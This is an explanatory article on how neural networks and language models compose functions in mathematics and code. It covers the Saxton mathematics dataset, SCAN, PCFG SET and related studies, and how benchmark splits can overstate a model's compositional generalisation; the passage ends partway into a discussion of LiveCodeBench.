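# How neural models compose functions in mathematics and programming, and what the benchmarks measure

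## What does it mean for a model to compose functions?

Function composition means applying one function to the output of another. If f takes the title of a book to its author, and g takes an author to a year of birth, then g(f(x)) takes a title x to the year its author was born. Long calculations and many ordinary questions have this form, and computer programs consist mostly of such chains. Researchers use them to test neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The basic question is whether a network that can do each step can also chain the steps, and whether it still can when its training data lacked that particular chain.

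*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large dataset of school mathematics questions. In one example, f(x) = 2x + 3, g(x) = 7x - 4 and h(x) = -5x - 8, and the task is to find g(h(f(x))). The functions are applied from the inside out, first f, then h, then g, which is not the order in which the question lists them.

```
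f(x)       = 2x + 3
h(f(x))    = -5(2x + 3) - 8   = -10x - 15 - 8   = -10x - 23
g(h(f(x))) = 7(-10x - 23) - 4 = -70x - 161 - 4  = -70x - 165
```

The expression -10x - 23 appears in neither the question nor the answer, but anyone who solves the problem this way has to work it out, remember it, and then apply g to it. It is an intermediate result, a value that one step produces and the next step needs. Saxton and colleagues list "working memory" for this expression among the skills the question requires, along with parsing the symbols, putting the functions in the right order, and adding and multiplying.

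In this example, the coefficient -70 is 2 × (-5) × 7, which is the same in any order. Applying g before h by mistake gives -70x - 93, where only the constant is wrong. A model could therefore get the coefficient right by multiplying three numbers, without ever forming -10x - 23. A model could also compose the functions correctly without forming -10x - 23, by first combining g and h into -35x - 60 and then substituting 2x + 3 for x, which again gives -70x - 165. So if a search inside a network doesn't find -10x - 23, the network may still have composed the functions.

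### The same chain in code and in facts

Here are the same three functions as a Python program, with a number in place of the unknown:

```python
def f(x): return 2*x + 3
def h(x): return -5*x - 8
def g(x): return 7*x - 4

y = f(1)      # 5
z = h(y)      # -33
print(g(z))   # -235
```

When a computer runs this code, it stores 5 as y and -33 as z. A language model predicting the printed number without running the code or seeing the comments has to work out those values itself. The names y and z show where the intermediate results belong, but not what they are. Saxton and colleagues chain some of their mathematics questions similarly, with "Let x = ..." followed by a question about x.

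Factual questions can have this structure as well. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on tasks such as going from a book to its author's birth year. For example, *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was written by John Boyne, who was born in 1971. Researchers call these two-hop questions and call the middle item, here John Boyne, the bridge entity. The algebra problem defines f, g and h in full, but here the model has to know who wrote the book and when he was born, so a wrong answer may only mean that it never learned one of those facts. A right answer is also ambiguous, because some web page in the training data may well put the title and the year side by side.

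An experimenter can get around the missing facts by putting them in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses what may be the simplest version of this test, with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three link people born in the same year, and the last is the question. To answer, a model has to follow one link and then look up one year. Guessing scores 33.3%. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on a trillion tokens of text, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers beat guessing, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These models are small by the standards of 2026, so the result is limited evidence about the best commercial systems. It does suggest that a model that can do the first step can't necessarily do the second step after it.

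### Inside one pass, or written down

The tokens in that experiment are words or pieces of words, the units that a language model reads and writes. Most language models are transformers, and much of the terminology for their inner workings comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, a transformer maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than which token is there. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads from the residual stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and the layers between them process information within each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector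 into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass.

So a transformer has two places to put something like -10x - 23.

A model can keep an intermediate value in the residual stream within a single forward pass. One layer has to write the value early enough for a later layer to read it, and the number of layers is limited (GPT-3 has 96). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, shows what this can look like. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and used a tool that turns the vectors at each layer into a ranked list of words. The model wrote out no intermediate steps, but 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

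A model can also write out an intermediate value in its chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to its answer. Once the model has written "h(f(x)) = -10x - 23", those tokens are part of the input to every later forward pass. The text serves as memory, and each new token adds another pass through all the layers, so the model gets more steps of computation as well as somewhere to store the results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a model reasoning "in its head", meaning during the forward pass, and "thinking out loud" in a chain of thought.

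A model can answer immediately, without showing any working, and still use more than one forward pass. The answer "-70x - 165", for example, is several tokens long, so the model runs several passes to write it, and by the time it gets to the constant, its input already includes the "-70x" it wrote. This is one reason studies of the inside of a model tend to use tasks with very short answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick used single words, names or numbers as inputs and outputs so that they could concentrate on a few token positions and one pass.

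### New combinations, longer chains, larger numbers

A model that has seen g(f(x)) a million times may have learned it as a single function, without representing f and g separately. To find out whether a model can combine parts, researchers test it on combinations it has not seen in training. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that the model learned separately or in other combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes it as the ability to "systematically recombine known primitives or rules". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) give the example of a person who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax".

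"Not met in training" covers several different situations, though, and papers do not always distinguish them. Suppose a model has learned three fixed functions f, g and h, and the only chains in its training data were g(f(x)) and h(g(x)).

The model has seen f feed into g and g feed into h, so a test on h(f(x)) measures whether it can handle a new combination. The chain has a familiar length, and the model has already seen f come first and h come second. A test on h(g(f(x))) measures whether it can handle a longer chain, since it has never had to do three steps in a row. A test on g(f(x)) with x = 7,350,000 uses a familiar chain with larger numbers than before. A model that fails this test may have no trouble with composition and just be bad at multiplying big numbers, in which case it will probably fail on f alone.

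Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argue for testing different aspects of composition separately. They call recombining known parts "systematicity" and going beyond the lengths seen in training "productivity". They also test whether a model works locally, evaluating an inner part the same way wherever it appears. In arithmetic it should, because 14 - (2 + 3) equals 14 - 5. Saxton and colleagues include larger numbers, more numbers and more compositions among their extrapolation tests, which go beyond the training range, so a single average over those tests mixes different kinds of failure.

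A deeper problem with the word "compositional", which Hupkes and colleagues also point out, is that the textbook principle behind it rules out almost nothing on its own. Under that principle, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. A giant table that treats every expression as a single part and lists its meaning satisfies this. The principle becomes restrictive only once somebody specifies the parts and the rules. This is easy in mathematics and programming, because the question or the code states the functions outright.

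### Where the question came from

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network of the kind then in fashion. They observed that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", although someone who had merely memorised a phrase book could know one and not the other. They concluded that thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, that connectionist theories had no place for such structure, and that networks could at best be the machinery on which a symbol-using mind runs. This was a claim about human minds, and it left open what an artificial network could learn to compute. Interest in that question grew quickly once sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another, became good at machine translation.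 Lake and Baroni trained such networks to turn simple commands into actions, and found that they were almost perfectly accurate on a random sample of unseen commands but did very poorly on a version of the "dax" test. Saxton's mathematics questions followed soon after. By then, according to Hupkes and colleagues, there were many experiments and little consensus, partly because people disagreed about what they were testing for.

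### Right, represented, used

Some of that disagreement persists because three separate claims all tend to go by the name "the model composes functions".

In the weakest sense, a model composes functions if it gets the composed answer right. This is easy to check by comparing its answer with the correct one, here -70x - 165, but the check doesn't show how the model got there. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal layers of Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta, on questions it answered correctly. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. But they found no trace of the director when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. The model may have gone directly from film to year, or it may have encoded the director in a form their tools missed, although a second method of reading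 the vectors gave similar results.

The next claim is that the model represents the intermediate result, meaning that a researcher can read it off the internal vectors, which is called decoding or probing. Decoding a value does not show that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused value to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model read a Spanish passage, and researchers could decode "Spanish" from its vectors whether it had to name the language or just continue the text. When they overwrote that representation with "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. To continue the text, it must have used information about the language from somewhere other than the representation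 they had found. On two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge entity but their higher layers often failed to use it.

A structured internal representation does not guarantee correct answers on new combinations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) discusses networks whose training data contained the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, and which often made errors when it appeared as the object. One possible explanation in that paper, still a hypothesis, is that a network forms structured representations only for combinations it has already encountered. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics would be right that networks can form such representations, and their supporters would be right that networks can fail on new combinations.

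The strongest claim is that the model uses the intermediate result, meaning that its answer depends on it. Testing this requires intervening on the intermediate result and checking how the answer changes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Anthropic researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is convincing because 6 is the answer the second step should give if it received "ant" from the first, whereas crude damage to the network could change the 8 to almost anything. Even so, the two-step route may not be the only one. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California in the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Sacramento, but they also found evidence of a shortcut operating alongside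 the two-step route.

The same test would work on the algebra problem. If an experimenter replaces -10x - 23 with -10x - 20 inside the model, and g takes its input from there, the answer should become -70x - 144. If the model still writes -70x - 165, either it computed the answer another way or the experimenter missed another copy of -10x - 23.

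## What does the Saxton mathematics dataset measure?

The Saxton mathematics dataset mostly measures whether a network can answer new questions of types that appeared millions of times in its training data. Some of these types chain functions together, but the interpolation test, which has new questions of the same types, contains the same kinds of chain as the training data. The extrapolation test has larger numbers and longer sums, but its chains of functions are not longer. The scores are good evidence of how well the networks of 2019 did school mathematics, but much weaker evidence of whether they could combine functions in new ways.

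### How the program builds a question

Saxton and colleagues wrote a program that generates questions together with their answers. The program can produce any number of questions at a chosen difficulty, and its answers are more reliable than those collected from textbooks or volunteers, though its wording is less varied. The questions follow a national school curriculum up to age 16, excluding geometry, and also cover other topics that test algebraic reasoning. Each module of the program generates one type of question, such as solving a linear equation or finding the tens digit of a number. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, count 56 types.

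Every module has a type for what goes in and a type for what comes out. Solving a linear equation gives an integer. Evaluating a polynomial takes a polynomial and an integer and gives another integer. When the output of one module has the type that another module needs, the program can chain them with the "Let x = ..." pattern or a variation on it. Here is an example in the dataset's format that chains the two modules just described:

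```
Suppose 3*x + 4 = 19. Let f(n) = n**2 - 7*n. What is f(x)?

Solving it:     3x + 4 = 19   ->   x = 5   ->   f(5) = 25 - 35 = -10
```

The program works backwards. It picks the answer, -10, and the intermediate result, 5. It then finds a polynomial that turns 5 into -10, and finally an equation whose solution is 5. Other modules also work backwards. To produce a function whose derivative is 6x + 2, for example, the program integrates 6x + 2 and adds a random constant, which differentiation will remove.

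Saxton and colleagues generated questions backwards from their answers because questions generated forwards tend to be trivial or far too hard. A product of random numbers is zero if any of them is zero, and a random pair of simultaneous equations rarely has whole-number solutions. But working backwards leaves regularities that a network can exploit. For instance, every linear equation in the dataset has a whole-number solution, so a network never has to output a fraction such as 5/3 when solving one.

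A question can have up to 160 characters and an answer up to 30. The generating program discards anything longer and tries again, which probably removes questions that chain many steps more often than single-step questions. An answer scores 1 if it matches the expected answer character for character, and 0 otherwise. If the expected answer is "-70*x - 165", a network that writes "-165 - 70*x" scores 0, although the two expressions are equal.

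The score for a module is the average over its questions, and the overall score is the average over modules. Finding the tens digit of a number therefore counts as much as composing two polynomials. A network that failed every question in the module for composing functions would lose less than two percentage points on the interpolation test.

### Keeping test questions out of the training data

The program generated 2 million training questions for each module, or about 112 million in all. With that many, some of the test questions could easily appear in the training data too. The copy distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 1,999,998 training questions per module because the program divides them equally into easy, medium and hard, and 2 million isn't divisible by three.

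To limit this, the program generates test questions so that any particular one has a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. A given training question therefore has at most that chance of matching a randomly generated test question. Adding this up over the training set gives the maximum overlap:

```
2,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.02
```

At most 2% of the test questions in a module can also appear in its training data. A few modules use another method to limit this overlap. For questions about clock times, for example, the program reserves about half of the possible durations for testing.

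The same probability setting also controls difficulty, since a larger space of possible questions generally means larger numbers or more terms. Training questions range from a setting of 3, where any particular question has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, to a setting of 10, where the maximum is 1 in 10 billion. Interpolation questions are new to the network, but they all have a setting of 8, so the training data include both easier and harder questions.

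The 2% limit also applies to whole questions, not to the way they combine modules. If the training data contain the example above with 4x + 4 = 24 in place of 3x + 4 = 19, the test version counts as new. A network that has seen many thousands of such variations has had ample opportunity to learn how to handle a linear equation that feeds into a polynomial.

### The 2019 scores

Saxton and colleagues compared a transformer with several recurrent networks, which read a question one character at a time and update a running memory as they go. Most recurrent networks of the period used a design called LSTM. The team also tried a newer one, the relational memory core, whose memory can have several separate slots. All of them were general-purpose networks with no built-in mathematics. These are the scores, as fractions of 1:

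| Network | Parameters | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM | 18 million | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Simple relational memory core | 38 million | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| LSTM with attention | 24 million | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| LSTM with attention, reading in both directions | 26 million | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Relational memory core with attention, reading in both directions | 39 million | 0.54 | 0.43 |
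| Transformer | 30 million | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The transformer scored clearly higher than its rivals on both tests, with about the same number of parameters. Its average fell from 0.76 to 0.50 on the extrapolation test, but the two averages cover different material, so the fall does not show how much performance drops beyond the training range. The extrapolation test has only 15 modules, six of them in arithmetic, and none in calculus or in the area that covers evaluating and composing polynomials. A fair comparison would use the same modules for both averages.

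Surprisingly, extra memory did not help with questions that need intermediate results, evidently because the networks had not learned to store those results there. The best settings the researchers found for the relational memory core used a single slot, which gave up the multiple slots that had made it look promising. A differentiable neural computer, which is a recurrent network with a separate memory that it can write to and read from, reached only 10% accuracy after a day of training. Most of the other networks passed that level in under an hour. Giving an LSTM more time to compute worked better. The performance of an LSTM with attention improved as the researchers added up to 16 blank steps between the question and the answer.

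Every network was nearly perfect at rounding and at finding the digit in a given place. Comparisons were also easy, even as the last step of a chain, but a good score on these composed comparisons is weak evidence of composition. One question defined k(c) = -611c + 2188857 and asked whether k(-103) differs from 2251790 (it doesn't). The network has to evaluate k and then compare the result, but the answer can only be "True" or "False", so guessing at random would get half of such questions right. Other comparisons require only a rough idea of each number's size, and Saxton and colleagues found that networks learn size easily.

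The hardest questions included factorisation and testing for prime numbers, which people find hard as well. The transformer gave the prime factors of 235232673 as 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1487, when they are 3, 13, 19 and 317453. Other mistakes looked less human. One transformer correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the researchers left off the full stop.

The team also gave the transformer 40 questions from British mathematics exams for 16-year-olds, leaving out any with a graph, table or figure. It got 14 right, roughly the level of an E grade. This result has almost no bearing on composition, because the questions involve tasks such as expanding and factorising expressions or solving equations, and none requires composing one named function with another.

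### Did the networks use shallow tricks?

For composition, the most interesting result is a gap between three arithmetic modules. The expressions below are illustrations, with the transformer's accuracy on each module:

```
Add or subtract several numbers       3 - 5 + 4 + 8 - 6         90% or more
Multiply or divide several numbers    (3 / 5) * (4 / 8) / 6     90% or more
Mix all four operations               (3 - 5) * (4 + 8) / 6     around 50%
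```

In the first line, each number adds or subtracts its own amount whatever the others are, so a network can process them all at once. The second line is similar, because each number goes on the top or bottom of a single fraction. In the third line, a network has to calculate that 3 - 5 is -2 and 4 + 8 is 12 before it can multiply them. Saxton and colleagues note that the answers in all three modules have the same distribution of values, so larger answers can't explain the gap. They infer that the networks never learned to manipulate values step by step and instead learned "relatively shallow tricks" that work on many modules. They draw the same conclusion from other modules that need intermediate results, including polynomial evaluation and function composition.

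This may well be right, but it rests on differences in accuracy. The researchers did not look inside the networks to see whether -2 and 12 were there, and a network that did compute every intermediate result could produce the same scores by making mistakes along the way. The generation code normally gives an arithmetic expression between three and seven operations at the difficulty of the interpolation test. Suppose that a network carries out every operation in the right order, gets each one right 87% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. Its expected accuracy, if all five lengths are equally common, is:

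```
(0.87^3 + 0.87^4 + 0.87^5 + 0.87^6 + 0.87^7) / 5 ≈ 0.51
```

One objection is that long sums have about as many operations, yet the transformer got at least 90% of them right, which would take about 98% reliability per operation. Fractions may be one reason it did so much worse on mixed expressions. The code uses only whole numbers in expressions with just addition and subtraction, but expressions that allow division can also require adding two fractions. That takes a common denominator, which neither of the other two modules requires. The mixed module therefore differs from them in more than its need for intermediate results, and matching the final answers does not remove the difference.

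The networks' behaviour on long sums is better evidence that something was missing. They could add larger numbers than they had seen in training, but they failed completely when a sum had more terms than the ones in training. Someone who keeps a running total can add a list of any length. Saxton and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks add all the numbers in parallel instead of calculating partial sums.

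The LSTM and the transformer both added 1 + 1 + ... + 1 correctly with up to six ones. With seven ones they answered 6, and with more they gave other wrong answers. Length alone can't explain this, because the training data had sums of up to ten numbers, and the networks could correctly add seven numbers that included -34, 53 and -936. The researchers say they have no good explanation. They suggest only that the networks may calculate partial sums, use the differences between the numbers to keep track of which ones belong together, and fail when all the numbers are the same.

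That suggestion is hard to reconcile with their explanation for the failure on longer lists, because only one of the two assumes that the networks calculate partial sums. Both are guesses made without looking inside the networks, and accuracy can't settle which is right. The errors do show that neither network had learned a general procedure for addition, since such a procedure would not depend on whether the numbers differ. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) later analysed the internals of two transformers trained on the dataset.

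### Which chains are in the tests?

The generation code builds a composed question from two to four modules. It uses the same function, with the same limits, for the training data and the interpolation test, and changes only the difficulty setting. It reserves no combination of modules for the test. With 2 million training questions for each composed module and a few dozen modules at most, a network has very probably seen every pairing in the test. A good interpolation score on composed questions shows that the network can handle familiar chains with new numbers.

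The extrapolation test has no module with longer chains of composed functions, although Saxton and colleagues mention "more compositions" in the main text of their paper. The extrapolation modules listed in the appendix instead use larger numbers, longer arithmetic expressions, longer lists to sort or search, larger polynomials to factorise, and more letters to draw from a bag in the probability questions. The code matches the appendix. It has no extrapolation modules in the calculus and polynomials categories, where most of the function composition takes place. The extrapolation questions on factorising polynomials and comparing numbers each use a single module, so they involve less composition than many of the training questions.

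Longer mixed arithmetic comes closest to the text's description, "more compositions". The phrase could fairly apply because each operation is a function, and an expression with more operations and brackets usually has more intermediate results. But a network's score on these problems would not show whether it can evaluate a chain of five named functions after training on chains of up to four.

Some of the other extrapolation tests go only slightly beyond the training data. Networks train on sorting up to eight numbers and are tested on sorting nine or ten. The probability questions go from at most four drawn letters in training to five in the extrapolation test. People who get the dataset from a secondary source may not run even these tests. TensorFlow lists one training split and one test split of 10,000 questions for a module, and the loading code for Hugging Face's *math dataset* names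 three training categories and an interpolation category.

The tests also don't score intermediate results. In the example with f(x), a network that wrongly solved 3x + 4 = 19 as x = 2 would still get full marks, because f(2) = 4 - 14 = -10, the same as f(5). A network that correctly found x = 5 but made a mistake in the subtraction and answered -11 would score zero, the same as one that couldn't solve the equation at all.

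This would be fairly easy to fix. The program uses the value x = 5 to write the question, but it saves only the question and the final answer. Someone could change it to save the 5 as well, train a network on chains of two or three modules, and test it on chains of four. They could also leave one pairing out of the training data, such as linear equations that feed into polynomials, while keeping plenty of examples of each module on its own and in other chains. Either change would make the dataset a much better test of composition, with almost no extra work beyond the training.

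### Later work on the dataset

Schlag and colleagues set a new record on the dataset within months, using a modified transformer called the TP-Transformer. Its attention layers bring in information from other positions and also encode how each position relates to the ones the information came from. In 3 - 5, for example, it could in principle mark the 5 as the number to subtract, rather than just record that a 5 is nearby. They hoped this would help the network represent the structure of an expression.

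On mixed arithmetic, where models did poorly in the original 2019 study, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* reports about 83% accuracy for a TP-Transformer and 61% for a standard transformer. Explicit structure may not account for the whole gap, because the TP-Transformer trained for 1.7 million steps and the standard one for only 700,000, and the paper notes that such differences may have affected the results. The standard transformer also scored higher than the one in the original study, which reached roughly 50% but was smaller and trained for 500,000 steps. This improvement doesn't show whether the larger transformer had learned better shortcuts or had started to compute the values in brackets.

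Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that small design choices can make a large difference to extrapolation. Training on the whole dataset took too much compute, so they used two modules, one for adding or subtracting a pair of numbers and one for finding the digit in a given place. They trained on each separately and tested on larger numbers than in the training data. A standard transformer scored 0.89 on addition and subtraction but only 0.12 on place value. A transformer that encoded the distance between characters instead of each character's position, and used the same weights in every layer, scored 0.97 and 0.75.

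It makes sense that relative positions would help with place value, because the tens digit is always second from the right, while its position counted from the left changes with the length of the number. A network that relies on counting from the left can identify the tens digit in numbers of familiar length but pick the wrong digit in a longer one. Csordás and colleagues also report that the different designs all scored close to 100% on familiar kinds of question, so the ordinary test did not reveal the difference between them. Some of the extrapolation failures in the 2019 scores may have had similarly mundane causes.

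Neither module involves a chain of functions, so these results are not evidence about composition, but the reason for sharing weights is relevant to it. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, and Csordás and colleagues argue that such a network learns successive operations in successive layers. If the network has only seen h applied second, it may have learned h only in a later layer, and then it can't use h on a question that needs h first. When layers share weights, an operation learned in one layer is available in all of them. The composed modules in the Saxton dataset would have been a good test of this argument if someone had first removed some orderings of the functions from the training data.

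Current language models do far harder mathematics than anything in this dataset, including research problems, so the 2019 scores are not a guide to what they can do. The networks in the table had at most 39 million parameters and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A current model can write down "x = 5" first and then work out f(5), or write a short program and run it. High scores from such a model would still be hard to interpret, because the questions have been on the web since 2019 and it may have trained on them. The generation code can produce new questions, but the combination of steps would still be familiar, because school algebra books teach students to solve an equation and substitute the result into a formula.

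## When does a test contain combinations that are really new?

A combination of functions is really new to a model if the training data contained neither that combination nor another that gives the same outputs. Most benchmarks check only whether the same chain of function names appeared in training. But two chains with different function names can compute the same function, and a model that has learned one may get the other right without composing anything.

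What a benchmark can show therefore depends on its split, which is how the experimenter divides the examples between training and test. Holding back some combinations for the test, which the Saxton dataset doesn't do, isn't always enough.

### Sixteen pairs of four functions

Take four functions on numbers: add 1, add 2, double and negate. There are sixteen ways to apply one of them and then another. In this table the row gives the function applied first and the column the one applied second:

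| | then add 1 | then add 2 | then double | then negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **add 1** | x + 2 | x + 3 | **2x + 2** | -x - 1 |
| **add 2** | **x + 3** | x + 4 | 2x + 4 | -x - 2 |
| **double** | 2x + 1 | 2x + 2 | 4x | **-2x** |
| **negate** | -x + 1 | **-x + 2** | -2x | x |

Suppose an experimenter holds out the four pairs in bold and trains a model on the other twelve. All four pairs are new to the model, but only one produces a new function, -x + 2. Each of the other three produces the same function as a pair in the training data. For example, adding 2 and then 1 is the same as adding 1 and then 2.

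A model could memorise the twelve trained pairs and ignore the order of the names. It would get x + 3 and -2x right and the other two wrong, and its score of 50% would look like partial success at composition.

In this split, each function comes first in three of the training pairs and second in three. If the experimenter instead held out all four pairs that begin with "double", training would never include doubling as a first step, and a transformer with separate weights in each layer might fail for that reason alone. The 1,820 ways to hold out four of the sixteen pairs therefore don't all test the same ability.

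### SCAN and PCFG SET

SCAN, the dataset that Lake and Baroni used, contains commands such as "jump twice". One of its splits is random. In another, some commands appear only on their own in training and are combined with others in the test. In a third, the training outputs have up to 22 actions and the test outputs are longer.

The length split mixes two difficulties, producing longer outputs and handling unseen combinations. Csordás and colleagues note that cutting off the training data at 22 actions removes some combinations entirely, and that these make up 80% of the test. Their best transformer scored 20% on this split, but 100% when they moved the cutoff to 26. It could evidently produce outputs longer than those in training, so the missing combinations were probably the main obstacle at 22.

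Hupkes and colleagues tested the two abilities separately with PCFG SET, a dataset of instructions for editing strings. The function nearest the string applies first:

```
repeat A B C         ->  A B C A B C
swap repeat A B C    ->  C B C A B A     (swap exchanges the first and last items)
```

For their systematicity test, they removed four pairs of neighbouring functions from the training data, including "swap repeat", but kept the functions themselves in other chains. For their productivity test, they trained on up to eight functions per instruction and tested on nine or more. Their transformer scored 92% on an ordinary test, and Csordás and colleagues later improved its scores on the other two:

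| Test | Hupkes and colleagues | Longer training | Relative positions and shared weights as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new pairs | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| Nine or more functions | 50% | 65% | 85% |

Hupkes and colleagues suggested that their models might learn frequent pairs of functions as single units, which would work well until a test contained an unfamiliar pair. That may have happened, but at least some of the failure came from undertraining, because much of the original gap closed when Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25.

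The four new pairs may not have been entirely new, either. PCFG SET includes a "copy" function, which returns its input unchanged. The split keeps "swap repeat A B C" out of training but allows "swap copy repeat A B C", which gives the same output.

### How many chains does a model need to see?

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial functions so that they knew exactly which combinations each model had seen. Most of the functions replace each of ten symbols with another according to a fixed table. Each question lists five functions and six symbols to apply them to. In the main experiment, each of the five positions has its own four functions plus the identity function, which changes nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

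Some models wrote out the symbols after every function, and others gave only the final answer. These are the results that *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* reports for models that wrote out every step:

| Chains in the training data | Accuracy over all 3,125 chains |
|---|---|
| 21 chains with at most one function that does anything | 14% |
| The same 21, plus 10 random chains | 93% |
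| 25 random chains | 75% |
| 50 random chains | 98% |
| 100 random chains | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of correct symbols, so guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on each function separately scored barely higher, and ten examples of real chains were enough to fix most of the problem. Memorisation can't explain the accuracy in the last row, because 100 chains are only 3% of the total.

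But the 100 chains were enough only if each function stayed in its usual position. When the researchers moved even one function to a position where the model had never seen it, accuracy fell to between 10% and 13%. Training on some chains with functions out of place helped. A model trained on 100 of these chains, along with the 21 single-function chains and 10 ordinary ones, scored 48% on chains in which all five functions were out of place.

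Models that gave only the final answer did much worse. After training on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains, such a model scored 66%, which sounds like moderate success. However, that average includes the 2,000 chains it trained on. If it got all of those right and guessed on the rest, it would score:

```
trained chains:  2,000 / 3,125 × 100%  =  64.0%
new chains:      1,125 / 3,125 × 10%   =   3.6%
total                                  =  67.6%
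```

So the 66% doesn't show that the model could handle even one new chain. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, also criticise averaging over trained and new chains.

### Different names for the same function

Pruthi and colleagues use the term "composition equivalence" for two chains that give the same output for every input in a given set. The identity function is an easy way to produce them. In a second version of Ramesh's experiment, all five positions shared the same four functions and the identity. There were still 3,125 ways to write a chain, but dropping the identities leaves a sequence of between zero and five functions:

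```
1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different functions
```

Pruthi and colleagues tested how much it matters when different chains of functions do the same thing. They trained small transformers on two sets of six functions. One set used random substitution tables, and no two chains of them did the same thing. The other used ordinary string operations, such as sorting letters, extracting the vowels and finding the most common letter, and different chains of these often do the same thing. For instance, sorting a string before finding its most common letter doesn't change the answer.

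The researchers trained on a random 80% of the chains and tested on the rest. On the substitution tables, models that gave only the final answer scored 0% on new chains, even chains of two functions. After the researchers added identity functions, the scores were nearly perfect. A chain of six functions and one identity can be written seven ways, because the identity can go in any position without changing the result. The chance that none of a test chain's six equivalents is in the training data is about 0.2^6, or 1 in 15,625.

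They then varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in training, using chains of six string operations. Accuracy rose from below 1% when none did to 10% when half did and 78% when all did.

These figures depend on a very loose definition of "equivalent", because string operations often agree on some inputs and not others. Pruthi and colleagues linked two chains if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, then put all chains connected by such links into one class. When they raised the threshold to 95% in another set of runs, accuracy with supposedly no overlap rose from 4% to 84%. They conclude that models also benefit from partial overlap, which seems right.

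But the loose rule sorts all 720 chains into 14 classes, and two chains in the same class might not agree on any input. Chains in a class also tend to end with the same functions, so holding out a whole class removes many examples of that ending. The substitution tables don't have this problem, so they are cleaner evidence.

Models that give only the final answer can succeed on chains that amount to new functions, although Pruthi and colleagues say that such models fail. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a model on pairs made of one substitution table and one reordering of the symbols, with 25 of each. Each of the 625 pairs is a different function. After training on 250 of them, the model scored 99% over the whole set without writing out any steps. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that these pairs are easier because one function changes the symbols and the other changes only their positions.

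### Familiar functions in unfamiliar places

A chain can also be hard because a function appears somewhere the model isn't used to, as in Ramesh's experiment. Pruthi and colleagues call this "module coverage" and measure it by comparing how often each function occurs at each position in training and in the test. For one position, the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

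```
gap = sum over functions of  p_test × log(p_test / p_train)
```

In the table of sixteen pairs, each function comes first in a quarter of the training pairs and a quarter of the bold ones, so the gap is zero. If the experimenter holds out the "double" row instead, doubling comes first in every test pair and in no training pair, so the gap is infinite. Pruthi and colleagues calculate a similar gap for neighbouring functions.

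Accuracy fell steadily as the gap between positions grew, even for models that wrote out every step. These models had been almost perfect on random splits, where the gap is small. A benchmark that uses only random splits can therefore make a model look more flexible than it is.

Models could take shortcuts even when they wrote out the steps. On the string operations, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and still gave the right final answer. This never happened on the substitution tables, where no two chains are equivalent.

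### A test on real programs

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from problems on programming websites. They used the part where a model predicts a program's output. Different people's solutions to the same problem should compute the same function, even if the code looks quite different, so they are natural examples of equivalent compositions.

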